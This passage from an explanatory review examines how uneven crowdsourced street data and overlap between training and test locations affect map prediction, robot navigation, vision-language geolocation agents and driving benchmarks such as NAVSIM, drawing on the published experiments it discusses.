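| turning at a constant speed | 3.72 m | 5.08 m |
| slowing down towards useful structures | 2.84 m | 3.34 m |

Because the team deleted the buildings on purpose, the missing data can be identified as the cause of the larger errors. But this was one simulated route, and much of the error was vertical, which matters less to a robot on a sidewalk. (The paper says that the second lidar system reduced the error on the incomplete map by 42%, but its own figures give 34%.)

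Roads can partly make up for missing buildings, and OSM contains far more of the world's roads than of its buildings. *InterKey* (Tran, Berrio and colleagues, 2025) recognises junctions by the layout of their roads and buildings. On KITTI, a public set of recordings from a car, it found the car's position to within five metres in 54% of cases, against 29% and 20% for two methods that rely on buildings. The relative gain was largest on a route where trees hid most of the buildings. Those buildings were on the map, but the software can't match a building that is missing from either the map or the car's view. InterKey also differs from the other two methods in matching only at junctions, so its use of roads may not explain the whole gain.

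One missing building may matter little if many others are in view. *MatchCityLoc* (2026), a method for locating drones with 3D city models, was about as accurate after researchers removed one visible building, large or small, from the model. Tests of a similar drone method, *PlanarCityLoc* (2026), suggest that large visible structures contribute most to estimating the position. These tests did not use crowdsourced maps, and a drone typically has far more buildings in view than a robot on the street. *OSMLoc* (2024), which matches single street-level images to OSM, can fail when tall buildings block most of the view except the road and one facade. If OSM lacks that building, the method has almost nothing to match.

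Other sensors can help a robot cross a gap in its map if they provide an independent position. *Multi Sensor Fusion for Navigation and Mapping in Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) tested a vehicle with a lidar map that had been deliberately damaged in two areas, with some data deleted and noise added to the rest. The software detected the damage from a large difference between the position from map matching and the position from satellite navigation and motion sensors. It then rebuilt one of the areas from new lidar scans as the vehicle drove through, leaving only a small misalignment. This would be harder between tall buildings, where satellite positions are also poor.

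### When uneven data may be good enough

Uneven data doesn't always produce a poor model. A zebra crossing in a village looks much like one in a capital, so a model trained on thousands of urban crossings may need few rural examples. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) prove a general version of this in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*. If some setting of the model's parameters gives exactly the true relation between inputs and answers, then, under certain technical conditions, no other method can beat ordinary training on the uneven data by more than a constant factor. The researchers argue that large modern models are flexible enough to come close to this exact fit.

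If no setting of a model's parameters gives the true relation between inputs and outputs, training has to trade some errors against others, such as urban against rural ones. Giving under-recorded scenes more weight can then help. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) cites earlier research for this distinction between models that can represent the true relation and models that cannot.

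Even the best possible method can perform badly. In Ge and colleagues' result, the limit on the extra error is proportional to

Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) ÷ n

Here n is the number of training examples. The Fisher information matrices I_S and I_T measure how much a typical example reveals about each of the model's parameters, with I_S describing the training data and I_T describing actual use. Tr adds up the diagonal entries of the product. If predictions in rural scenes depend on parameters that the training data reveal little about, I_S is small for those parameters and its inverse is large, so the possible error is large too. In the extreme case where urban and rural scenes have nothing in common, a set of 10,000 photographs that is 1% rural contains only 100 that are useful to a robot in the country.

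The theorem also assumes that labels are correct and that cues mean the same thing everywhere. When labels are missing, a more flexible model only reproduces the map's omissions more exactly.

Some evidence suggests that training on crowdsourced photographs can help in new places. Zou and colleagues tested their method on KITTI roads that did not overlap with the places in their Mapillary training set. When they added the Mapillary photographs to KITTI's own training images, the share of positions correct to within one metre rose from 27% to 38% along the road and from 68% to 72% across it. They did not vary how evenly the photographs were spread, so it is unclear whether a more balanced set would have done better.

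## How agents perform outside well-covered places

In 2024, Ho and colleagues trained a bird's-eye-view model on crowdsourced Mapillary photographs and OSM labels from four American cities, then tested it in two other American cities, six cities abroad and three remote places. Its scores held up fairly well in the new cities but were only about half as high in the remote places. Sparse coverage could explain that drop, but so could unfamiliar cameras, unusual roads or faulty labels. More recent tests of robots and vision-language models also show worse performance in some places than in others, and it is usually unclear how much of the difference comes from gaps in the data.

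### A training set dominated by Los Angeles

The team started with 15.9 million Mapillary photographs of six cities. They kept recent pictures from 17 camera models with good image quality. They then removed pictures whose recorded position or direction disagreed with the one that Mapillary had reconstructed from overlapping images, and thinned out those within four metres of another picture in the same sequence. About 1.2 million photographs remained, and their distribution was far less even than at the start:

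| City | Photographs at the start | Photographs kept | Share of the final set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 4,150,000 | 879,400 | 73% |
| Chicago | 1,422,000 | 162,400 | 13% |
| New York | 3,161,000 | 79,200 | 7% |
| San Francisco | 2,825,000 | 37,700 | 3% |
| Houston | 3,452,000 | 29,400 | 2% |
| Pittsburgh | 914,000 | 15,900 | 1% |

Before filtering, Los Angeles had 1.3 times as many photographs as New York; afterwards, it had 11 times as many. Most of this change came from filtering by camera, which kept 47% of the recent photographs from Los Angeles but only 9% of those from New York. A training set can therefore contain few photographs of a place even where volunteers have taken millions. Because Ho and colleagues reserved Houston and Pittsburgh for testing, Los Angeles supplied about three quarters of the training photographs. The team gave some types of surface extra weight during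 training but describe no such correction for cities.

The labeling software drew a map of the OSM features around each photograph and rotated it so that the camera pointed up the page. Where OSM had no sidewalk, the software inferred one from the type of road, so a label could show a sidewalk that doesn't exist.

The model, Mapper, extracts visual features from a photograph with DINOv2, a general-purpose image model. It then estimates how far away each part of the scene is and uses these distances to place the features on a top-down grid. For each grid cell, it predicts the probability of each of the six classes, such as road, sidewalk or crossing.

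### Scores in new cities

The team scored the predictions by intersection over union (IoU). For sidewalks, this is:

IoU = cells that are sidewalk in both the prediction and the label ÷ cells that are sidewalk in at least one of them

A perfect prediction scores 100%, and one with no overlap scores 0%. The measure is strict for narrow features. The cells are half a metre wide, so a two-metre sidewalk is four cells across. If a prediction has the right width but is half a metre to one side, three of five cells overlap and the IoU is 60%. If it is off by one metre, two of six cells overlap and the IoU falls to 33%.

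Here are the averages for roads and sidewalks. TIIM and SkyEye are older models trained on professionally collected recordings, TIIM's from Boston and Singapore and SkyEye's from Germany.

| Test places | Mapper | TIIM | SkyEye |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houston and Pittsburgh | 41.10% | 17.11% | 17.14% |
| London, Stockholm, Berlin, Zurich, Tokyo and Sydney | 37.26% | 21.21% | 20.87% |
| Willow (Alaska), Ely (Nevada) and Owen Springs (Australia) | 21.04% | 20.55% | 18.62% |

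Mapper's large lead in Houston and Pittsburgh is partly due to the test labels, which came from the same software as its training labels, including the inferred sidewalks. The older models' IoU for sidewalks was below 1.5% in these two cities, against 27.55% for Mapper, and a different way of drawing sidewalks could account for some of that gap. Mapper also has a newer image encoder and adjusts to different cameras, so the crowdsourced data may not explain the whole lead.

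Tests with labels from other sources were less one-sided. On the recordings from Boston and Singapore, Mapper scored 45.97% without any training there, close to the 47.83% of TIIM, which was trained on them. This is good evidence that a model can learn something general from crowdsourced photographs. On the German recordings, which neither model was trained on, TIIM scored 38.80% and Mapper 35.46%. However, large parts of the German maps have no labels. Ho and colleagues show a frame in which Mapper predicted a sidewalk reasonably well but lost points because it was unlabeled.

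The six foreign cities test Mapper on unfamiliar streets more than on sparse coverage. All six are large cities in rich countries, and none is obviously poorly mapped. The results there are weak evidence of how Mapper would perform in Faisalabad or Dakar.

### The drop in remote places

In the three remote places, Mapper's lead over TIIM shrank to half a percentage point. All three models failed on pictures of open highways. Mapper's training cities probably included few such views, which would make open highways a gap in environmental coverage.

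Other things changed at the same time, though. The team switched off the camera filter to make this test harder, so some pictures came from cameras unlike those in the training set. OSM may also lack more features in these places, in which case a correct prediction would count as an error. The test used only about 1,100 photographs.

The average IoU can be misleading in rural areas because sidewalks count for half of it, and many rural roads have none. A model with an IoU of 42% for roads and zero for sidewalks would average 21%, the same as Mapper. Mapper's road predictions may therefore have worsened less than its average did.

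Testing Mapper in Chicago with the unfamiliar cameras would show how much of the drop came from the cameras. Checking a few hundred of the rural labels by hand would show how much came from the labels. Without those controls, the rural result is consistent with an effect of uneven coverage but doesn't establish one.

### What local photographs added

Another comparison in the same experiment is better evidence about coverage, because the test places stayed the same. Ho and colleagues also trained a version of Mapper with photographs from Houston and Pittsburgh, and tested it in parts of those cities that it had not trained on:

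| Class | IoU without local photographs | IoU with local photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Road | 54.65% | 58.28% |
| Sidewalk | 27.55% | 30.75% |
| Parking | 2.66% | 13.79% |
| Terrain | 1.83% | 6.70% |
| Building | 15.78% | 13.80% |
| Crossing | 0.06% | 0.05% |

The model averaged 41.10% on roads and sidewalks without any local photographs and 44.52% with them. This difference of about three and a half points is far smaller than the 20-point drop between these cities and the remote places. Streets in Houston and Pittsburgh presumably look enough like those in Los Angeles or Chicago that local examples add little. Local photographs made a much larger difference for parking, so a city can resemble the training cities in some respects but not others. The figures are also a little noisy, since extra data should not have made the building predictions worse.

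### Almost no crossings

Mapper's IoU for crossings was close to zero in Houston and Pittsburgh, and local photographs did not improve it. This is a more serious weakness for a delivery robot than the rural average.

Mapper's poor performance on crossings probably comes from what it learned from the crowdsourced data. Faulty test labels can't fully explain it, because Mapper's IoU for crossings was also only 0.06% on the professionally labelled recordings from Boston and Singapore. TIIM, which had trained on those recordings, scored 29.41%. Mapper can learn crossings, since its IoU rose to 10.80% when the team trained it further on a tenth of those recordings.

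Missing labels are one candidate. The software did not infer missing crossings, and the team counted a cell as a crossing only if Mapper's estimate reached 50%, which is out of reach if volunteers have mapped fewer than half of the crossings. (The extra weight on some classes during training complicates this argument, because it can push the estimates up.)

Small position errors are another possible explanation. The filter allowed up to three metres of disagreement about where a photograph was taken. If a label is three metres too far along the street, the road and sidewalks still line up fairly well because they run in that direction, but a crossing can end up entirely in the wrong place.

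More photographs with the same faults would not help under either explanation, which is consistent with the result in Houston and Pittsburgh. Comparing OSM's crossings in the training cities with a city survey would help distinguish the two. If OSM contained nearly all of the crossings, position errors would be the more likely cause.

### A robot tested in Zurich

The Zurich robot's path-drawing model also learned from Mapillary photographs, but its training paths came from photographers' routes and a teacher model rather than from OSM labels. For 288,000 examples, software reconstructed the camera's positions in a sequence of photographs and drew the route the photographer later walked onto the earlier ones. For a larger part of the training set, Patel and colleagues drew paths by hand on several hundred photographs, trained the teacher model on these and similar examples, and used it to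 draw paths for several commands on each of 106,000 other photographs. A crossing missing from OSM can still appear in this training set if a photographer walked over it.

The team also balanced the types of scene. They kept every suitable picture of a trail fork or a crossing but limited street junctions to 90,000 pictures and plain stretches of street to 15,000. If the model lacks examples of rare scenes, this balancing matters more for performance in unfamiliar places than the number of cities does.

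In the simulated old town of Zurich, the robot attempted ten missions of 152 to 864 metres, three times each. A run counted as a success if the robot stopped within five metres of the destination and used the zebra crossing at every road. The robot succeeded in 83.3% of the runs with perfect satellite positioning and in 63.3% with a drifting error of about seven metres. Even with that error, fewer than 6% of its crossings were outside the stripes.

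The team then ran four missions on real streets:

| Mission | Length | Surroundings | Operator interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starbucks | 426 m | city centre | 0 |
| Snipes | 248 m | city centre | 0 |
| Dieci | 312 m | city centre | 0 |
| Mendokoro | 1,368 m | field paths, forest trails and campus | 2 |

The two interventions, at the campus entrance and on an open plaza, came after the robot had completed a turn but the command to turn was still active. The robot did not have this problem on the forest trails. One trip is weak evidence, but it suggests that the number of street photographs of a place is a poor guide to its difficulty, since a trail with one obvious way forward can be easier than a plaza in a heavily photographed city.

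These missions don't test how the robot would cope with a badly mapped district, because the team planned the routes on OSM and the simulation took its sidewalks and crossings from the same source. A crossing that volunteers had missed would have been absent from both the map and the simulated street. The team also repaired crossings whose geometry did not match reality.

Researchers could fix this by deleting a crossing from the planner's map, leaving it in the simulated street, and repeating the mission. The ten missions include only 14 road crossings, so the work would be modest, and Patel and colleagues plan to release the simulation. Li and colleagues similarly deleted buildings from OSM to test a lidar system.

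Some of the robot's errors are unrelated to street data. When the team replaced the vision-language model's commands with perfectly informed ones, failures fell from five to three in 30 runs, though these counts are too small to measure the difference precisely. In the replayed decisions, the general model made critical errors in about 8% of decisions about entering a crossing and 10% of those about leaving one. GPT-6 Sol, a newer commercial model, had an overall critical error rate of 3.2%, compared with 5.1% for the general model. Better general models could therefore make the robot more reliable without new photographs or map edits.

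### Policies trained on walking videos and robot recordings

Some navigation policies (models that choose a robot's movements) learn from web videos that people filmed while walking through cities. These videos probably have an access skew too, since people film where they like to walk. CityWalker, one of these policies, succeeded in 20.0% of its runs on the same ten missions as the Zurich robot.

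In 18 of CityWalker's 24 failed runs, the robot got stuck, mostly at obstacles along the sidewalk, so these failures are not clear evidence that it struggles in unfamiliar streets. When Patel and colleagues combined CityWalker's predicted paths with their own controller, which steers around obstacles, the success rate rose to 36.7%. In 16 of the 19 failures with this controller, the robot reached its destination but crossed a road outside the marked crosswalk. CityWalker steers towards satellite waypoints, which do not show where the crosswalk is.

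The controller and the waypoints explain most of these failures, so the missions provide little evidence about how the origin of the training videos affects performance. The same caution applies to VAMOS, another policy that follows waypoints, which went from 13.3% to 63.3% with the new controller and the same training data.

Patel and colleagues also cite work by Suomela and colleagues and by Hirose and colleagues that trains policies on crowdsourced robot recordings, but they did not include those policies in their comparison. One advantage of robot recordings over pedestrians' videos is that the camera is at the right height. But they exist only where somebody has sent a robot, so they could easily cover fewer kinds of street than the videos.

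### Guessing a location in Street View

In *GeoAgent*, Mukherjee, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) placed six vision-language models in Google Street View and had them work out where they were. Each model could take up to eight actions, such as turning or moving forward, and updated its guess as it went. The images are Google's, and most of the models are general ones with undisclosed training data, so any effect of crowdsourced data is indirect at best. The task is also narrower than navigation, since a robot can follow a sidewalk without recognising the city.

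The test has 1,200 sites in 100 cities, 46 of them in developed regions and 54 in developing ones. Models were further off in the developing regions, as these three examples show:

| Model | Average error, developed regions | Average error, developing regions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 646 km | 1,317 km |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1,622 km | 2,472 km |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,783 km | 3,713 km |

Sites in the same city resemble each other, so the team also compared the regions by repeatedly resampling whole cities. The gap in average distance was statistically significant for all six models, but the gaps in naming the right city or country were not. GPT-5 Mini named the right city at about 34% of the sites in developed regions and 35% in developing ones.

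These results are compatible if wrong guesses in developing regions are farther from the true location. Geography alone could cause some of that extra distance. A model that mistakes one European country for its neighbour may be off by a few hundred kilometres, while the plausible alternatives to a Pacific island can be an ocean away. At the 13 sites in Melanesia and Polynesia, GPT-5 Mini's average error was more than 10,000 kilometres. If roughly 500 of the 1,200 sites are in developing regions, leaving out these 13 would lower that group's average from 1,317 to about 1,075 kilometres and shrink the gap by about a third.

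A city's fame seems to matter more than its region's level of development. Mukherjee and colleagues sorted the cities into five tiers by annual visitors. GPT-5 Mini, when given four fixed views instead of exploring, averaged 76.1% accuracy in the most visited tier and 55.5% in the least visited. All five cities in the top tier are in developed regions. Once the team accounted for the tiers, development no longer had a significant effect for any model. That analysis also used the logarithm of distance, which reduces the influence of a few very large errors, so the tiers may not be the only reason the effect lost significance.

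Visitor numbers are a rough proxy for the amount of training data, because tourists presumably publish far more pictures of New York than of Butare in Rwanda. But heavily visited cities also tend to have distinctive landmarks, which would make them easier to recognise even if a model had learned from the same number of pictures of every city. A difference in performance between the visitor tiers could therefore come from the amount of training data, the cities' appearance, or both.

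The quality of the test pictures is a less likely explanation. Pictures from developing regions were slightly newer, with a median age of 2.5 years against 3.1, and about equally sharp. However, the team picked random points within two miles of each city's centre and dropped those without navigable Street View, so the test has the same kind of coverage gap as the data it is meant to examine. A point in an informal settlement that Google's cars can't enter, for example, would have been excluded. If models do especially badly in such places, the true performance gap is larger than measured.

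The paper also gives conflicting figures for the difference between developed and developing regions in how often Gemini 3.0 Flash named the right country. One chart shows a difference of almost 26 percentage points, while a later table shows 2.5 points, with a range that includes zero. The gap in distance is more reliable because the resampling supports it for every model.

For embodied agents, how the models explore may matter more than the regional gap. Moving deliberately reduced average error by 466 to 1,079 kilometres compared with moving at random for five of the six models. The sixth, Geo-R1, rarely produced a valid action and hardly moved. But exploration mostly refined guesses that were already reasonable. The median error of the first guess was 847 kilometres in rounds that ended with the right city, against 2,341 kilometres in the others. Lifting the limit of eight actions brought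 no consistent improvement, and Llama 4 Scout's average error rose from 1,779 to 3,137 kilometres even though it took three times as many actions.

An agent with little data about a region is more likely to start with a bad guess. It may then keep that guess however much it looks around, which could compound the effect of the coverage gap. Newer models have surpassed these six models, so they may recover better from a bad first guess.

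### Finding a drink in Beijing and New York

*CitySeeker* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tests models on a task closer to a robot's work. The agent receives a request such as "I'm thirsty" and moves through street panoramas about 20 metres apart until it decides it has found a suitable place. It succeeds if it stops within 50 metres of the target. The panoramas come from Google and Baidu, so this too tests general models on images collected by companies.

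The best model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, succeeded on 21.1% of the routes, compared with 30.1% for people and 13.9% for an agent that chose directions at random. GPT-4o and its smaller variant did poorly in Beijing and best in New York. Wang and colleagues suggest that the training data may have favoured American cities, or that New York's grid may be easier to navigate. They concluded from an experiment across languages that language was not the main cause.

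A grid could help any agent, including the random one, so comparing each model with the random agent in each city would separate the two explanations better than comparing raw scores. Differences between Google's and Baidu's cameras could also affect the scores.

Differences between cities could also be due to chance. The test set has 1,257 routes in eight urban areas, or about 157 per area if they are evenly divided. With a success rate near 18%, the standard error would be about three percentage points for one city and about 4.3 for the difference between two. A difference of less than eight or nine points could easily be luck, particularly if someone picks the best and worst of the eight cities after seeing the results.

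Beijing is also an imperfect example of a poorly covered place, because Baidu has photographed it for its own street-view service. Whether a city is well covered depends on the model's training data, which OpenAI has not published for GPT-4o.

Wang and colleagues also gave the agents a map of the whole area, and the agents' success rate fell. A more complete map may therefore not improve navigation if the agent can't relate it to what the camera shows. The Zurich robot makes better use of its map, perhaps because software first turns the route into short directions, each for a single manoeuvre.

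### Separating the data from the place

Beijing and New York differ in their streets, signs and cameras as well as in how much data a model has about them. Comparing regions can therefore reveal a problem without identifying its cause. Changing the data for the same place is more informative. Ho and colleagues did this when they added photographs of Houston and Pittsburgh.

An experiment in *CitySeeker* gives indirect evidence of how much local data helps vision-language agents. On a subset of 650 routes, the agents could look up records from earlier trips through the same streets, including which way an agent had gone at each point and how often that had worked. This raised Qwen2.5-VL-32B's success rate from 19.9% to 26.9%, which at first sight is a large benefit from local data.

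But a simple memory of the current trip, with no records from earlier ones, raised the rate to 25.4%. Most of the improvement may therefore have come from remembering anything at all, since the basic agent had no memory of its previous steps. For GPT-4o-mini, memory of the current trip worked better than the local records, at 19.4% against 18.3%. The records from earlier trips seem to have added little, although the test was small and none of the records were crowdsourced.

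Researchers could also check whether an agent's errors vary with the density of data in each place. The Zurich team's test set would be a good starting point. It contains 31,012 examples from 116 cities and regions, so they could plot the average error in each one against its number of training examples. That number would be a better measure than the number of Mapillary uploads, because the team capped each city's share.

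Comparing errors across regions with different amounts of data would have two problems. The test examples come from only 1,524 photo sequences, or about 13 per region, so many of the regional averages would be unreliable. Heavily photographed regions may also have wider sidewalks or clearer markings, which would reduce errors there even if the extra data made no difference.

Removing data on purpose would avoid the second difficulty. The training set of Ho and colleagues has almost 880,000 photographs from Los Angeles, enough to train several versions of Mapper with different neighbourhoods left out or thinned to a tenth, and test them all on the same streets. Only each neighbourhood's coverage would change, not its cameras, labels or street design. Leaving out ordinary residential streets would probably do little harm if similar ones remained elsewhere in the city. Leaving out every hillside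 road or every street without a sidewalk would be a much harder test, and closer to what happens when volunteers avoid a whole type of place.

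## How overlapping training and test locations hide failures

An experiment that leaves out a neighbourhood works only if the training set contains no other photographs of the same streets. The usual ways of splitting data do not ensure this. A car travelling at 36 km/h that takes two pictures a second takes one every five metres. A random split often puts one picture in the training set and its near-identical neighbour in the test set, so a model can score well by memorising the place.

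Even if developers put each drive entirely in the training set or the test set, the two sets can share streets because drivers return to the same ones. Suppose that four drives pass along a street, that one of them is in the test set, and that each of the others independently has a 70% chance of being in the training set. The chance that at least one of those three is in the training set is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%, so the model has almost certainly learned from that street. This is location leakage, in which information about the test places reaches the model during training.

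A geographic split prevents leakage by dividing the land into districts and putting all the data from each district in the same set, however many drives or photographs there are. The study of OSM's buildings split its data by blocks of grid squares, and Ho and colleagues reserved Houston and Pittsburgh for testing.

Uneven coverage probably makes leakage worse. If a dataset had 100 photographs of each of ten popular streets and one photograph of each of 100 quiet streets, a test set made from a random fifth of the photographs would contain about 200 from the popular streets and 20 from the quiet ones. A model that recognised every popular street and failed on every quiet one would score about 91%.

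That example is invented. The measurements below come from driving datasets that companies collected with their own cars, so they show how much models depend on places the cars have visited but don't measure the effect of crowdsourcing.

### Overlap in map prediction

Two of these datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, each contain about 1,000 short drives. Researchers use them to train models that predict the lane dividers, road edges and crossings around a car from its cameras. The official training and test sets contain different drives, but the same place can appear in both. *StreamMapNet* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) points out that this overlap is less of a problem for detecting cars and pedestrians, which differ from one drive to the next. The road stays the same, so a model can memorise it.

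They compared the areas that the training and validation drives covered. Lilja, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, measured distances between individual scenes and then tested several models on separated places. The last two rows give the scores of one of them, MapTRv2:

| | nuScenes | Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Validation area that training drives also covered | 85% | 54% |
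| Validation scenes within 5 m of a training scene | 79% | 45% |
| MapTRv2 score, original split | 72.7 | 65.3 |
| MapTRv2 score, separated places | 26.2 | 55.2 |

The score is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100. A predicted line counts as correct if it lies within a set distance of a real one, and the score averages the results for distances of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres.

Lilja and colleagues also trained MapTRv2 on four times as many frames from the same nuScenes drives. Its score rose by up to 24.9 points on the original split but by at most 0.7 on the separated one. The extra frames seem to have helped the model memorize the training streets while adding almost nothing it could use elsewhere. If this holds for crowdsourced photographs, a hundred more pictures of a popular street could raise a robot's score on a test that includes that street without improving its performance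 on other streets.

Leakage can also mislead developers about how to design a model. Training MapTRv2 to also estimate depth raised its score from 56.6 to 59.8 on the original nuScenes split, but Lilja and colleagues found no significant benefit when the training and test locations were separate. The models ranked largely the same on both splits, so the original split still had some use for choosing between them.

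### New streets and new cities

A delivery company that adds a few streets to its area in Boston faces an easier problem than one that launches in Miami. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Instructed Structure Injection for Generalizable HD Map Construction*, tested the same map prediction method under both conditions, training it anew for each division of the data:

| Test places | nuScenes | Argoverse 2 |
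|---|---|---|
| Original split, with overlap | 64.8 | 63.8 |
| Other streets, same cities | 39.8 | 60.4 |
| Other cities or districts | 23.6 | 44.8 |

On Argoverse 2, testing on new streets in the training cities lowered performance by only 3.4 points. Training on Miami and Pittsburgh and testing in the four remaining cities lowered it by another 15.6. A developer who tested only on new streets would have had little warning of this second drop.

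The nuScenes figures are harder to interpret. Its "city" split has Boston and the One-North district of Singapore in the training set and two other Singapore districts in the test set, so the test city also appears in training. Yuan and colleagues calculated that the split by streets also has some overlap, with training drives covering 11% of its validation area.

Separating the training and test streets lowered scores far more on nuScenes than on Argoverse 2, probably because nuScenes covers only about five square kilometres in two cities, compared with 17 in six. Lilja and colleagues concluded that nuScenes is too small to train current map prediction methods adequately. A model that has memorised a small area can score well when the test streets overlap with the training streets, but it has few kinds of street to learn from.

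Test scores also depend on which cities are held out. When Lilja and colleagues held out different groups of cities in Argoverse 2, MapTRv2's score ranged from 40.5 to 48.8. A model's score in one held-out city may therefore not predict its score in another very well.

Some researchers now test models on places separate from the training locations as standard. In *MapLightning*, Zheng, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) used Lilja and colleagues' split, which puts training and test data on separate streets. They reported scores of 35.3 on nuScenes and 63.3 on Argoverse 2, higher than those of the earlier models they retrained. The nuScenes score is still less than half of MapTRv2's score on the original split.

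### The same scenes with and without an earlier visit

A poor map does not always lead to poor driving. To find out whether leakage also affects the path a car plans, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, examined NAVSIM, a widely used driving benchmark with scenes from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. In its first version, a model receives one moment of sensor data and plans four seconds of driving. Software then simulates the plan and calculates a score of roughly this form:

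score = no collision × stays on the road × weighted average of safety margin, progress and comfort

A plan that leaves the road therefore scores zero, however good it is otherwise.

In this version, 89.6% of the test scenes lie within four metres of a training scene. Poh and colleagues assigned whole districts to training, validation or testing, which reduced the overlap to 0.2%. All four cities appear in every set, so the new split tests models on new streets in cities already seen in training.

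The team compared the two versions of each model, one trained on the original split and one on the geographic split, on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on. Only the version trained on the original split might have learned the place from another drive. Scoring each version on its own test set would have been misleading because the two test sets contain different scenes. Scored that way, LTF, a camera model, lost only 0.3 points, and a model without any sensors gained 2.3.

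The last two columns divide these scenes by whether a drive in the original training set had passed within five metres in nearly the same direction. A positive gap means the version trained on the original split scored higher.

| Model | Original split | Geographic split | Gap | Gap where a training drive passed | Gap elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.5 | 81.4 | 6.1 | 6.9 | 0.7 |
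| LTF | 81.0 | 77.2 | 3.8 | 5.0 | −2.8 |
| DrivoR | 93.2 | 89.7 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| Ego-MLP (no sensors) | 64.3 | 62.8 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

Ego-MLP uses only the car's own motion, so it can't recognise a place. Its 1.5-point loss roughly indicates how much the other differences between the training sets matter. The models with sensors lost more than twice as much.

The last two columns are the strongest evidence. The original training set's advantage was concentrated at places that the training drives had visited, and at the other 1,172 scenes the models trained on it were no better. A training set that was better overall should have had an advantage everywhere. At those other scenes LTF even did worse when trained on the original set, but this came from about ten drives by one vehicle in Singapore, and without them the gap was only −0.2.

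Poh and colleagues also examined scenes that were in DiffusionDrive's original training set but not in the geographic one. The gap was about seven points, roughly the same as at places covered by the original training data from another drive. Training on the same street therefore helped the model almost as much as training on the exact test scene.

Most of the loss came from complete failures, which matter most. With the geographic split, the share of scenes scoring zero roughly doubled, from 5.4% to 10.6% for DiffusionDrive and from 2.7% to 5.5% for DrivoR. Average scores on the original test don't show this increase.

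Some of these failures were small, however. About half of DrivoR's loss came from plans that left the road by less than half a metre. On one narrow street in Pittsburgh, both DiffusionDrive and LTF planned a path a few decimetres too far to the left, and their scores fell from 98 to zero. An equally small error could put a sidewalk robot over the kerb, but a score that drops to zero at the edge can make a modest change in steering look very large.

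The evidence is also stronger for DiffusionDrive and LTF than for DrivoR. The team trained the first two models three times on each split, and every pairing of runs across splits showed a performance loss, but they trained DrivoR only once on each split.

### Roads that no camera could see

DiffusionDrive and LTF also predict a map of their surroundings. About 65% of the area they have to map is outside the camera images or behind something. Poh and colleagues measured how well the predicted roads overlapped the real ones (the same IoU measure as in the tests of Mapper), separately for visible and hidden ground:

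| Model and training split | Visible road | Hidden road |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive, original | 66% | 65% |
| DiffusionDrive, geographic | 54% | 48% |
| LTF, original | 63% | 59% |
| LTF, geographic | 54% | 40% |

A model can infer some hidden road, because a road that disappears behind a truck usually continues. That may be how the versions trained on the geographic split still reached 40% and 48%. Such inference can hardly explain why DiffusionDrive, trained on the original split, mapped hidden road as accurately as visible road. In one scene it correctly predicted a whole junction that was out of sight. It uses only the current moment's sensor data, so it could not have relied on an earlier view of the junction. The remaining explanation is that it recognised the place and reproduced what it had learned from the training drives.

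In another scene, the reference map lacked a piece of drivable ground. The versions trained on the geographic split predicted the ground anyway. The versions trained on the original split left it out, as the map did, and got credit on the leaky test for reproducing an error in the labels.

Overlap could be a particular problem for models that learn from OSM. If volunteers have not mapped the sidewalk on a street, and photographs of that street are in both the training and test sets, a model can learn to omit the sidewalk there and be scored as correct. Nobody appears to have tested this with OSM labels.

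Planning a path appears to be enough for a model to memorise places, even without training to draw maps. When Poh and colleagues removed the map-drawing part of the training and repeated the comparison, DiffusionDrive's loss on the geographic split barely changed, from 5.6 to 5.5 points, and LTF's grew from 3.5 to 5.8. DrivoR, which has no map task, lost 3.4 points.

### The dispute over Pittsburgh

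Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) concluded in *Driving on Memory* that memorised locations were unlikely to be the main explanation for DrivoR's performance. They removed every Pittsburgh scene from the model's training data and tested it only in Pittsburgh. If the model had relied on remembering the city's streets, its score should have fallen substantially, but it rose from 39.0 to 42.7. They also found no drop in two simulated towns on another benchmark, Bench2Drive.

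The Pittsburgh test used NAVSIM's second version, which has two stages. The model first plans from a real recorded scene, then from artificial images rendered from positions the car might have reached next.

Another experiment in the same paper shows how much knowing a place can help on this benchmark. Löwens and colleagues switched off DrivoR's cameras and gave it stored views from earlier drives through the same location. These views show the road layout but not the current traffic. On NAVSIM's first version, the model scored 91.1 with the stored views, 93.7 with live cameras and 72.9 with neither.

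This doesn't contradict their Pittsburgh result, because a model with working cameras can see the road layout and may not need to remember it. But the experiment also shows that a model can score well on the benchmark while hardly reacting to traffic, a separate weakness that a geographic split would not fix. On Bench2Drive, where routes are longer and other road users force the car to respond, the version with stored views scored 34.7, against 61.0 with cameras.

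Poh and colleagues repeated the removal of Pittsburgh with DiffusionDrive and LTF, but scored them on real recorded scenes. Both lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one point in the other cities. Ego-MLP lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh, so part of the loss is probably unrelated to recognising places.

When all of Pittsburgh is removed from the training data, the model loses both its memory of particular streets and all examples of the city's typical road widths, junctions and hills. The geographic split better separates these two effects because it kept other Pittsburgh streets in the training data. Under that split, DiffusionDrive's gap was 16.1 points at places the original training drives had passed and 2.7 points elsewhere. Memory of particular streets therefore probably accounts for much of the loss, at least for that model.

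The disagreement remains partly unresolved because the two teams tested different things. Poh and colleagues did not repeat the Pittsburgh removal with DrivoR, the model that Löwens and colleagues used, or score their own models on the artificial images. A remembered path may be less useful when the car starts from a position off the recorded route. This could explain why memory had no visible benefit in the two-stage test, but neither team tested that explanation.

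The teams may not have removed the same data. Löwens and colleagues report that about 80% of training scenes remained after Pittsburgh was removed, while Poh and colleagues' counts give 91%. And chance could explain the rise from 39.0 to 42.7, since the first stage has only 174 Pittsburgh scenes from 19 drives. Löwens and colleagues gave no margin of error, but when Poh and colleagues scored DiffusionDrive on those scenes, the 95% interval for its drop in score ran from 12 to 29 points.

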